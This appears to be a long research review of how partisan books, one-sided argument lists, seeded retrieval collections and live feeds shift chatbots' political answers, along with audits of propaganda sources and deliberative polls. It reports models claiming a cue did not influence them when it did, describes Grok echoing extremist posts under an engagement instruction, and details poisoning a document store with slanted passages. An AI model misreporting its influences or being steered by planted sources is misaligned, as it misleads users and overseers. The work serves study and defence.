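Geng and colleagues report that reading a partisan text moved the models' stated answers towards that text's side. GPT-5's answers moved a net 7.2 points to the right after conservative works and 1.4 points to the left after progressive ones. Claude Sonnet 4's moved a net 4.5 points in each case. But Claude changed about 27 percent of its answers after the conservative works, so most of those changes must have cancelled out. If each change had been equally likely to go left or right, an imbalance as large as Claude's would still appear roughly one time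 in eight. GPT-5 changed only 15 percent of its answers after the same works, but about half of that remained as net movement, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. These calculations are rough because they treat answers to the same question after different books as independent. Still, the evidence of political drift is clearer for GPT-5 than for Claude, even though GPT-5 changed fewer of its answers.

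In a better experiment, the model would answer the questions several times, in more than one wording, both before and after reading the material. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) argues that a single answer to a political question should not count as a stable position unless it stays the same when the question is reworded. The experiment would also need a control for the repetition, since *From Drift to Coherence* found that a model's answers can drift at first simply because it answers the same question repeatedly.

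### Why the moves to the right look larger

In all four models with published results for each book, conservative works changed more answers than progressive ones. On average, conservative works changed 15 percent of GPT-5's answers and progressive works changed 6 percent. The corresponding figures were 27 and 9 percent for Claude, 15 and 11 for Gemini, and 34 and 20 for Grok 4. These results alone are not enough to conclude that conservative writing is better at persuading assistants, or that assistants have a hidden right-wing leaning.

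Geng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: the models started out leaning progressive. Before reading anything, GPT-5 chose the conservative option on 11 of the 51 questions, or about 22 percent. A progressive book could therefore move at most 11 answers to the left, while a conservative book could move up to 40 to the right. If all answers were equally easy to change, the conservative books would produce about 3.6 times as much net movement. The actual ratio for GPT-5 was about five, which is fairly close given the small numbers. Claude began with 31 percent conservative answers, which by the same reasoning should give a ratio of just over two, but its answers moved equally far in both directions.

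Rating scales have the same problem. When Geng and colleagues asked for ratings from 0 to 100, four of the conservative works moved Grok 4's answers 45 to 56 points away from the side where they had started, while no progressive work moved them by more than 1.2 points. But an assistant that already rates its support for a higher minimum wage at 95 can rise by only five points, however persuasive the book is.

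One partial remedy is to measure shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. This scale accounts for how little room a probability near 100 percent has to rise. For example, an increase from 50 to 60 percent in an assistant's probability of supporting a policy is the same size in log-odds as an increase from 90 to about 93 percent.

Differences between the books also complicate the comparison. *Mandate for Leadership 2025* makes proposals on many current policies, whereas Jürgen Habermas's *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, on the progressive list, is a history of public debate. The researchers did not pair each conservative work with a progressive one of similar subject and style. Reading a long text may also make answers more erratic. An assistant that starts with mostly progressive answers would then drift to the right after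 reading anything, because more of its answers could change from progressive to conservative than the reverse. Erratic answers can't explain a net shift to the left after progressive books, but they could inflate the shift to the right.

### Short lists of arguments

A short list of arguments can shift an assistant's answers. For *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote 30 contentious questions about politics, history and religion, such as whether the creation of the Federal Reserve was bad for the United States. Each question came with three to seven arguments for one side, 132 in all, and each argument was a single plain sentence with no rhetorical devices.

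Cisneros-Velarde put each question to five models with openly available weights 50 times, with and without the arguments, and recorded the majority answer. This makes the results less vulnerable to noise than those from the book experiment. The answer options were either "yes" and "no" or "I agree" and "I disagree", and each question was phrased either directly or as an invitation to confirm a viewpoint. The arguments were presented either as a paragraph (the block form) or as a record of a conversation in which the model had supposedly agreed with each argument in turn (the dialogue form).

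The arguments often had a large effect. When Llama 3.3 70B answered the 30 direct questions with "yes" or "no", its answers matched the arguments' viewpoint on 3 questions before it received the arguments and on 13 afterwards. For GPT-OSS-120B, the number rose from 4 to 18 when it received the arguments as a block. GPT-OSS-120B had been one of the models least responsive to books, which suggests that a few relevant sentences can shift a model's answers more than a long text it handles poorly.

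With "I agree" questions, the dialogue usually worked better than the block. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with one viewpoint when given no arguments, 12 after the block and 17 after the dialogue. With "yes" or "no" questions, the dialogue produced only one more "yes" from it. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that arguments work best when their form matches the question, so that a record of personal agreement suits a request for a personal opinion and an impersonal list suits a factual-sounding question. The results only partly fit this idea, since Mistral 7B agreed with 17 viewpoints after the block and only 5 after the dialogue. The number of arguments made no consistent difference. Answers to political questions were the most likely to change, and answers to religious questions were the least likely.

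Cisneros-Velarde reports that answers opposing the arguments never became more common, but the results table shows an exception in one of the 40 combinations of model, question form and presentation, where a single answer from Mistral 7B changed from neutral to "no". A few individual answers also moved against the arguments in other combinations. For example, Llama 3.3 70B switched from "no" to "yes" on 11 of the direct questions and from "yes" to "no" on one. Most answers did not change, and the models almost always declined to choose when a question invited them to confirm a viewpoint with "yes" or "no".

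Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found a similar pattern with the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each proposition, and Kaur checked the arguments' quality by hand. Four models then rated the propositions from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with and without an argument. The ratings moved by 0.5 to 1.4 points on average, depending on the model and the set-up. Mistral's average rating was -0.28 without an argument, 0.79 with a supporting one and -0.58 with an opposing one.

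The arguments sometimes reversed a model's position, even when Kaur let the model answer first and then gave it an argument for the other side. Models easily changed their positions on claims such as "Charity is better than social security as a means of helping the genuinely disadvantaged" and the view that punishment should matter more than rehabilitation. They held firm on others, such as the superiority of one's own race or the privacy of consenting adults. Kaur attributes some of this resistance to safety training. If that is right, an assistant's resistance on a few sensitive subjects is weak evidence of how it would respond to an essay on taxes or welfare.

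Some answers did not shift in the direction of the argument. DeepSeek-R1's average rating hardly changed after supporting arguments, though it fell by almost a point after opposing ones. Llama 3.2's answers moved slightly towards agreement when a single opposing argument was in the same message as the question. The model may generally agree more when the prompt contains more text, or the shift could be due to chance.

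Kaur also tested whether an argument's strength matters, using a collection of about 30,000 arguments rated for quality. The paper reports that strength influenced how often answers moved toward an argument's position, but it gives no figures. The experiment probably overstates how easily models would take a side in ordinary use, because the prompt asked for the "correct opinion" to reduce refusals and the models were older or smaller than today's leading assistants.

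Kaur calls the shifts sycophancy, but the prompts did not say that the user believed the argument, so persuasion would have produced the same results. Cisneros-Velarde tried to separate these two explanations by replacing each question's arguments with arguments written for a different question. The replacements worked much less well, though they should have worked nearly as well if models were only going along with whatever the prompt seemed to favour. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 14 of the 30 viewpoints after reading the matching arguments as a block, with one after reading arguments from another question on the same broad subject, and with none after reading arguments from a different subject.

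### Do the arguments matter, or the overall framing?

The results from swapping arguments suggest that models respond to content, but Geng and colleagues reached a different conclusion after removing content from the books. For each of ten political topics, they used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, to find the sentences in a book closest in meaning to the topic. They masked the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences and repeated the reading with Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1.

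Masking the on-topic sentences should have reduced the shift if they had caused it. With three conservative works, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers both when it read the full text and when 200 sentences were masked. DeepSeek's shifts were much smaller, and masking sometimes reduced them and sometimes increased them. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes mainly from the text's overall framing rather than from what it says about a particular topic.

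This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Each percentage is based on about 30 answers, so one changed answer shifts it by more than 3 points. An 80,000-word book contains perhaps 4,000 sentences, and masking 200 of them leaves many that could still affect an answer. A general argument against government interference is relevant to rent control even if it never mentions rent, but an embedding model may not rank it as close to the topic.

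In a second part of the same experiment, the researchers gave the models only the sentences closest to the topic, without the rest of the book. They say this changed the models' answers less than the whole book did, but Grok 4 changed 77 percent of its answers after ten such sentences from the conservative works, and 90 percent after 50. For Grok 4, then, a short selection of relevant sentences worked almost as well as the whole book, even though the book also worked almost as well with those sentences removed.

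Both explanations can be true, because the two studies removed different things. Cisneros-Velarde's arguments were short and neutral in tone, and had no named author. They offered little framing, so removing the relevant content left almost nothing to influence the answer. A book by Kirk or Marx has a consistent voice and view of society, and masking a few hundred sentences leaves both in place. The assistant in the book experiment also had to write a summary capturing the spirit of the text, which may have strengthened the framing.

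*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a useful way to combine the effects of framing and arguments. It treats examples in a prompt as accumulating evidence, and direct changes to a model's internal activity as shifts in its prior, meaning its inclination before the evidence. If partisan reading worked the same way, the log-odds of an answer would be the sum of the starting inclination, a shift from the framing and a contribution from each relevant argument. A plain list would act almost entirely through its arguments, while a long book could act through both its arguments and its framing. If either alone were enough to change an answer, removing the other would make little difference, which is roughly what happened with Grok 4. The paper did not test political books, so this is an analogy.

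There is some evidence that models have an internal feature through which framing could affect their answers. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) analysed how a language model represents 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A single direction in the model's internal activity ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one nearly 95 percent of the time. When Tam pushed the model's activity along this direction as it wrote, the text changed in tone and sometimes reversed its stance. A conservative book might push an assistant along such a direction without arguing about the question the assistant is asked.

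Post-training appears to weaken this mechanism. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) applied the same kind of push to a model before and after post-training. The internal partisan score moved by the same amount in both versions, but only the earlier version wrote partisan text, while the later one stayed balanced. If this holds more widely, assistants should resist framing better in free text than when a researcher forces them to choose a side, which is how Geng and colleagues measured most of their shifts. Neither study had a model read a partisan document, so neither shows that reading one changes answers through this mechanism.

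The two explanations lead to different, testable predictions. If content causes the shift, an essay on immigration should change answers about immigration but not about abortion, as op-eds did with human readers. If framing causes it, the essay should change both. Geng and colleagues' book list may point to framing, since Burke wrote in 1790 and made no arguments about TikTok or insurance for fertility treatment. Grok 4 changed 20 percent of its answers after reading Burke, but the study does not report which ones, and noise could explain about half of the changes. An experiment with matched essays, each tested on related and unrelated questions, would distinguish the two explanations better than another masking test.

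### Do models ever backfire?

Studies of people have mostly failed to replicate the backfire effect, in which an argument pushes someone away from the position it supports. The experiments on books and arguments also found little backfire in models, with only a few answers moving away from the side the text supported. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) had various models try to persuade a voter simulated by another model, and found that the voter rarely moved away from the persuader's side. GPT-5.1 did reverse direction in one experiment, but that was after it read balanced briefings rather than one-sided material.

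The main evidence of backfire comes from *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026). Its three tests concern moral choices and social bias, and none involves partisan reading. In one, a model must choose which of two groups of people to save from death. Another uses questions about stereotypes of age and wealth, and the third presents everyday dilemmas. The researchers recorded each model's choices without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with a matching cue favouring the other. Most cues were a single sentence, such as a claim that people in a recent survey preferred to save one of the groups.

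The cues moved choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. When the researchers repeated the unmodified questions, choices moved by 1 to 2.5 points, so noise cannot explain the effect. Most cues moved choices in the intended direction. Among statistically significant effects, 17.7 percent backfired in the life-saving task, 10.5 percent in the stereotype questions and 0.2 percent in the everyday dilemmas.

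GPT-5.2 accounted for much of the backfire. When it answered without first reasoning step by step, 75 percent of the significant effects backfired in the life-saving task and 73 percent in the stereotype questions. DeepSeek V3.2 showed almost no backfire. The other models were Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. The five models differed so much that an average would not describe any of them well.

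Backfire was most common with weak cues, such as the survey claim or "I think I heard somewhere that people tend to prefer saving" one group. In the life-saving task, it was also twice as common when a cue pushed a model away from an option it already preferred as when it pushed towards that option. When a cue backfired, the model had often objected to it in its written reasoning as unfair or discriminatory and then overcorrected, which may explain the backfire. Partisan material could provoke a similar reaction if it looked like an attempt to make the assistant discriminate. A book that a user wants summarized puts less obvious pressure on the assistant, which may be why Geng and colleagues' results show no comparable pattern.

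These audits also show that a model's initial lean cannot explain every asymmetry. In the first two tasks, Blandfort and colleagues examined cases where a model had no detectable preference between the options, and so had equal room to move either way. In about 40 percent of these cases, the model still responded more strongly to one side's cue than to the other's. A political assistant that gives balanced answers before it reads anything might likewise be easier to push in one direction than the other, and a test using only one side's material would not reveal this.

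After some of the choices, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it, and whether the attempt had worked. In 78 percent of the trials with a significant backfire, the model correctly identified the cue but said the cue had not affected its choice. GPT-5.2 usually gave this answer. DeepSeek produced only a few backfires, but in 92 percent of them it said the cue had pushed it the other way. An assistant that has read a partisan document may therefore recognise that the document is one-sided, tell the user that it was not influenced, and still answer differently because of the document.

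## What one-sided search results, document stores and live feeds do

In the experiments with books and lists of arguments, a researcher chose what the assistant read. When an assistant searches the web or a company's document store, software selects the text. It usually returns only a few passages, so the answer depends on what the collection contains and how the software ranks the passages.

### How a skewed pool produces a skewed answer

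Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. In a typical system, an embedding model compares the question with every document, and the system ranks the documents by how close they are in meaning to the question. The ranking measures relevance but not political side. Passages for and against a rent cap may be equally close to a question about rent control, and nothing in the ranking makes the system alternate between them.

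The system then keeps only a few of the top documents, which can exaggerate an imbalance. Suppose 60 percent of the relevant passages on each of many questions favour one side, and the system picks five at random. Three or more of the five will favour that side about 68 percent of the time. An assistant that always sided with the majority of its passages would therefore take that side on about 68 percent of the questions and the other side on about 32 percent, so a 20-point gap in the collection would become a 36-point gap in the answers.

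Developers usually tell the model to stick to the documents it receives. This makes the model less likely to invent things and lets users check its sources, but a model that follows its sources faithfully also passes on their slant.

One-sided sources can produce a one-sided answer even when every statement in both is true. Suppose rent caps both discourage new building and protect existing tenants from sudden increases. A collection with ten passages on the first effect for every passage on the second could be free of errors, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with an answer based on it. As Yang, Dong and colleagues point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), the usual automatic tests of retrieval systems would also miss the imbalance, because they measure whether an answer is relevant and whether the documents support it.

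### A test with accurate but one-sided documents

Yang and colleagues measured the effect with 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. They used a collection of about 52,000 documents, most of them irrelevant to any given question. Each topic had on average about 35 passages, split almost evenly between the two sides, from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates.

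The researchers then added two, four, five or seven short passages per topic, all arguing for the proposition in one copy of the collection and all arguing against it in another. A language model wrote the passages from ProCon's material. Two people checked 252 of the 588 passages. After a review of doubtful cases, they judged that the sources supported every verifiable claim and that each passage clearly took the intended side.

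The added passages made up between 6.4 and 18.9 percent of the ProCon material on a topic. Even at the highest share, only about 59 percent of the total would favour the side with the additions if the original passages were evenly split.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 received the five top-ranked documents. It had to answer in three to five sentences using only those documents, and it could not refuse or call them insufficient. GPT-5-mini then classified each answer as for, neutral or against, and agreed with human-reviewed labels on 45 of 50 answers in a separate check. The stance score is the average of these classifications:

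*s* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

Each *v* is the +1, 0 or -1 for one answer, and *n* is the number of questions with a usable answer. Yang and colleagues leave out refusals and blocked answers, because counting them as 0 would make an assistant that stops answering look neutral. A score of +0.373 means answers in favour outnumbered answers against by about 37 in every 100. A score of zero could come from 210 balanced answers or from 105 one-sided answers in each direction. The score doesn't measure left and right, because supporting a proposition is left-wing on some topics and right-wing on others.

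With no added passages, the score was +0.043. As the share of added passages rose from 6.4 percent to 11.9, 14.4 and 18.9 percent, the score rose from +0.115 to +0.230, +0.297 and +0.373 when the passages were in favour, and fell from -0.129 to -0.197, -0.234 and -0.325 when they were against. The evidence is weakest for the smallest share of favourable passages, where the 95 percent confidence interval (+0.014 to +0.215) includes the score without additions. At the higher shares, the shift is clear in both directions.

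The selection step helps explain why so few passages had such a large effect. At the highest share, added passages were only 19 percent of the ProCon material on the topic. But they made up an average of 1.7 of the five documents Claude received (35 percent) when they were in favour, and 1.4 (28 percent) when they were against.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the highest share with four other models. The last column of the table gives the distance between each model's two scores, which is the best figure for comparing models because it does not depend on where each one started.

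| Model | Score after additions for | Score after additions against | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | -0.325 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | -0.424 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | -0.095 | 0.413 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | -0.353 | 0.788 |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | -0.314 | 0.809 |

All five models moved toward the position the documents took, but Gemma moved about half as far as most of the others. Gemma gave no usable answer to nine questions after documents arguing against were added. Those missing answers do not explain the gap, because counting all nine as against would have lowered its score only to about -0.13.

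The prompt allowed the models no other source, so in one sense they were following instructions. But someone who asks whether pharmacies should sell birth control over the counter has not asked for a summary of five passages, and a slightly different collection would produce a different answer. The result is therefore relevant to political drift, although it probably overstates the effect in consumer products, where a chatbot can usually draw on its training, search again, or tell the user that it found only one side. The added passages were also more uniform than real writing, at 45 to 82 words each, and the study used only English and a single retriever.

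### Balancing what the model reads

Yang and colleagues propose balancing the documents after they are ranked and before the model answers. A small classifier labels each of the 20 top-ranked documents as for, against or neutral. The system then takes the two highest-ranked documents for, the two highest-ranked against and the highest-ranked neutral one. If a category has too few documents, the system searches down to the fiftieth document, and if that fails, it fills the gap with the next document in the ranking. In the prompt, they also warn the model that the documents may be unbalanced and ask it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

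The researchers tested the two parts separately. These are Claude's scores at the highest share of added passages.

| Remedy | Score after additions for | Score after additions against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | -0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | -0.291 |
| Balancing only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction alone did little, especially against the negative passages. If four of the five documents oppose a proposal and the fifth is neutral, a model that must base every claim on them has no arguments in favour to weigh. The instruction can make the model more cautious but can't supply that missing evidence. After balancing gave the model both sides, the same instruction removed most of the remaining slant. The instruction alone might do more in a product that lets the model use its own knowledge.

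With both parts in place, the other four models scored between +0.045 and +0.063 after supporting passages were added, and between -0.034 and +0.043 after opposing ones were added. The added passages may not have caused the small positive scores, since Claude scored +0.043 on the unaltered collection.

Balancing limits how many places one side can fill, so nobody has to identify which documents are suspect. It still let through about one added passage per question. A more common technique, which avoids picking documents that resemble each other, let through slightly fewer, but the score after adding passages that argued against was -0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing. That technique can still pick five passages that differ in wording but all argue for the same side.

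The weak point is the classifier, which labelled about nine in ten of the added passages correctly. Most of its mistakes confused for with against. On a question about electronic voting machines, two passages supported the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier, apparently misled by the negative language, labelled both as against. The model therefore received four passages in favour, one neutral and none against, and the number of added passages rose from three to four. At least one of the five selected documents was mislabelled for 30 percent of questions in the collection with favourable additions and 23 percent in the collection with negative additions. In the latter, balancing alone worked noticeably worse on the questions with such errors, but with the instruction added, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

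Sometimes the system has no suitable document to select. For the birth control question, 11 of the top 20 documents were in favour, 9 were against, and the classifier labelled none as neutral. Extending the search to the top 50 found no neutral documents either, so the system filled the last place with a third passage in favour. This happened in 10 of 420 cases, all on two topics.

The remedy adds little time, since classifying 20 documents on a graphics processor takes about 1.5 percent of the time Claude needs to write an answer. It also seems to help when nobody has added anything to the collection. A model judge's rating for how well answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and two human raters saw a smaller improvement. But a fixed quota suits only questions on which both sides have a serious case. If a user asks whether fraud decided an election that courts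 and recounts have confirmed, two passages on each side would make a settled question look open. Someone therefore has to make a political judgment about which questions get the quota.

### Partisan and state-backed sites in chatbot answers

Outsiders cannot add or remove web pages to see how a commercial chatbot responds, so most audits of deployed products look at which sites the chatbots cite and which claims they repeat.

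Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested how chatbots use "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets. It used six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. Of the 168 responses, 48.2 percent cited at least one of the sites, usually alongside other sources. Only one response mentioned that such a source was partisan. Two NewsGuard analysts described the audit in Politico magazine, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) reproduces the main figures.

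ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 of 24 responses (70.8 percent), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2 percent). The other five chatbots each cited them in 9 to 13 responses, and those counts are too close to rank.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3 percent of responses and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent. The analysts warn that this may be because the progressive sites publish more often. That would fit how retrieval works, since the side with more relevant pages will tend to appear more often in the results even if the ranking is politically neutral. The audit did not test this explanation.

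NewsGuard's audit shows that chatbots regularly select partisan pages as sources and almost never warn the user about them. NewsGuard took its questions from the sites' own coverage, so the 48 percent is not an estimate of how often voters encounter such sites when they ask about the election. A citation also doesn't show that a site changed the position an answer took, since a chatbot might cite a pink slime site for a candidate's age.

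In a larger test, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90 percent of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or the choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. But one of Forum AI's experts explains that a clear partisan lean and a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet both counted as failures (anchorchange, in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*). The 90 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many answers leaned towards a party, or whether the sources contributed to the lean.

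Audits of state-backed sites have mostly concerned Russia's war in Ukraine. Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages for *Talking points*, a report for ISD, an organization that studies extremism and disinformation. Each of five topics had a neutral question, a slanted one and one that demanded material to support a fixed pro-Russian view. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 11 percent of responses to the neutral questions, 18 percent of responses to the slanted ones and 24 percent of responses to the demands.

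With 100 responses of each kind, the difference between 11 and 18 percent could easily be chance, but the difference between 11 and 24 percent probably isn't, so the user's wording seems to affect what the chatbot retrieves. ChatGPT gave nearly three times as many Russian sources for the demands as for the neutral questions, whereas Grok gave about the same number for each. Some of the increase is unsurprising, since a user who asks for a list of war crimes by Ukrainians is asking for something Russian state media publish a lot of. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) shows that researchers were still raising the problem nine months later.

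The largest audit found much less to worry about. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe an automated system that wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news reports on Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 responses from five leading models. Less than 10 percent of responses to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for questions based on ordinary news. More than half of the responses that presented the Kremlin's view also questioned it. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network, a group of covert Kremlin-linked sites, but they cited reliable news sources far more often.

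Greene and Shapiro blame the higher figures in earlier work on small sets of questions. In their study's abstract, they add that earlier auditors did not explain clearly how they wrote their questions and did not allow for important sources of uncertainty in the models' responses. These are fair criticisms of an audit with 24 questions per chatbot, but a low average can still hide topics on which the rate is high.

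For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, which tracks online disinformation, wrote questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Researchers call these gaps in coverage data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and about 70 percent of the answers repeated the claim.

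That figure includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that it was unconfirmed. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28 percent, or about 34 and 20 percent of all their answers. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Mistral said in one answer that it had, while Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

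The results from GDI and from Greene and Shapiro are compatible, because the two audits counted different things and GDI deliberately chose subjects on which the collection contains almost nothing from the other side. Together, the results suggest that one-sided retrieval is a small problem for well-covered subjects and a serious one for obscure claims, which few users ask about.

GDI also tried a remedy, giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to 1. But the numbers of answers that agreed with the claim, 10 and 13 out of 34, were too small to show a difference. If a larger test also found no difference, one reason might be that other sites repeat the same claims. Like the instruction that Yang and colleagues tested, removing sources does not add the missing evidence.

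In the GDI test, Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI had to read the answers to work out which sources had influenced them. An audit that only counts links can miss material that the model used, and can also count material that the model cited in order to reject it.

### Grok and the live feed

A social media feed is harder to manage than a document store because it changes constantly and anyone can write in it. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X and reads the posts it is replying to. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that day that it was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025).

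A few days later xAI published an explanation, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company blamed an update to code that ran before the language model and was separate from it. For 16 hours, this code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user had led Grok to put agreement with earlier posts in a thread ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. xAI said other instructions had led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances to make its replies more engaging. The company removed the code.

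If this account is right, Grok's answers changed drastically while its weights stayed the same. In the retrieval experiment, Yang and colleagues told a model to resist a one-sided set of documents, with limited success, whereas xAI had in effect told Grok to go along with whatever it read. How far a feed shifts an assistant therefore depends partly on instructions that users normally cannot see.

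This account comes from xAI, however, and it suits the company because it clears the underlying model. Outsiders could not run the same threads through Grok with and without the instruction to check it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a few days before the incident, Musk promoted an update that was supposed to improve Grok's responses significantly, so the code that xAI blamed may not have been the only recent change. The model's training could have mattered too, since another model with the same instruction might have refused to imitate the posts. Replies in extremist threads also do not show whether Grok would have answered a question about taxes or immigration differently during those 16 hours.

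## What balanced reading does: deliberative polls and the same briefings given to models

If one-sided sources push an assistant's answers towards one side, the obvious remedy is balanced reading, which is material that gives the competing sides comparable space and strength. Much of the evidence on how it affects people comes from deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefings and discuss them. In 2026, two researchers gave the briefings from one American poll to language models.

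### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it and discuss it with others who disagree. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which organizers first conduct an ordinary survey of a random sample, before anyone in it has seen the project's material. They also prepare a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee whose members hold different views checks it for balance and accuracy.

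The participants then meet in one place, usually for a long weekend. The organizers assign them at random to small groups with trained moderators, who raise the arguments on each side and keep their own views to themselves. Each group agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree, and can send factual queries to neutral fact-checkers. At the end, the participants confidentially answer the original questionnaire again. The groups never vote or try to reach a joint decision, which reduces the pressure to go along with the majority.

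Answering the same survey twice can itself change opinions, so where possible a control group answers both questionnaires without reading or discussing anything. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two online deliberative polls that together covered 32 countries, and found that opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together between the two surveys. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited that movement to deliberation.

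### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered US voters met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. The survey organization NORC recruited them from a nationally representative panel, along with a control group of 844. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). All but three finished. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room Results*, the briefing booklet contained background analysis and the competing arguments.

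Fishkin and colleagues focus on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans the other, and the majority of each party was on the same side as its members at the extreme. The table gives the average ratings for six of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
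|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The parties ended up closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the researchers count the change as significant on 19. On all six proposals in the table, both parties moved in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle, and the gap narrowed on five of them because one party moved further. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent after the weekend, and Democrats also became more opposed to the idea. On the Green New Deal, the gap grew slightly. On the 21 other proposals,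 which had divided the parties less sharply, the two sides moved significantly closer on only five.

People who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would have happened anyway, since someone at the end of a scale can only move one way. But the difference from similar people in the control group was also significant on all 26.

Hostility between the parties fell much more than in the experiments with social media feeds, which changed ratings of the other party by about three degrees at most. On the same thermometer, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings changed by less than one degree. The increase was greatest among people who had given the most extreme answers on policy, though their ratings had also started lowest and so had more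 room to rise. A later poll in the series, on democratic reform, also produced many significant changes towards agreement between the parties, according to Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*.

Opinion shifted even when the material was balanced. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants moved left on immigration, from 4.34 to 3.17, and right on the economy, from 4.26 to 4.79. Overall they moved slightly left, from 4.14 to 3.87. The overall direction therefore depends partly on which issues the organizers choose.

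### Objections to the method

People who agree to spend a weekend discussing tax policy may be unusually open to changing their minds. The Dallas participants were 11 percentage points less likely than the control group to have stopped their education at high school, and they began about a third of a point more liberal on the ten-point score. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the two groups gave similar answers at the start to most questions of general political knowledge, and to questions about whether people who strongly disagree with them think clearly or have good reasons. They also compare changes in opinion rather than levels, which removes any difference in starting opinions. This would not remove a difference in how easily people are persuaded, so the results may not apply to those who would have refused to come.

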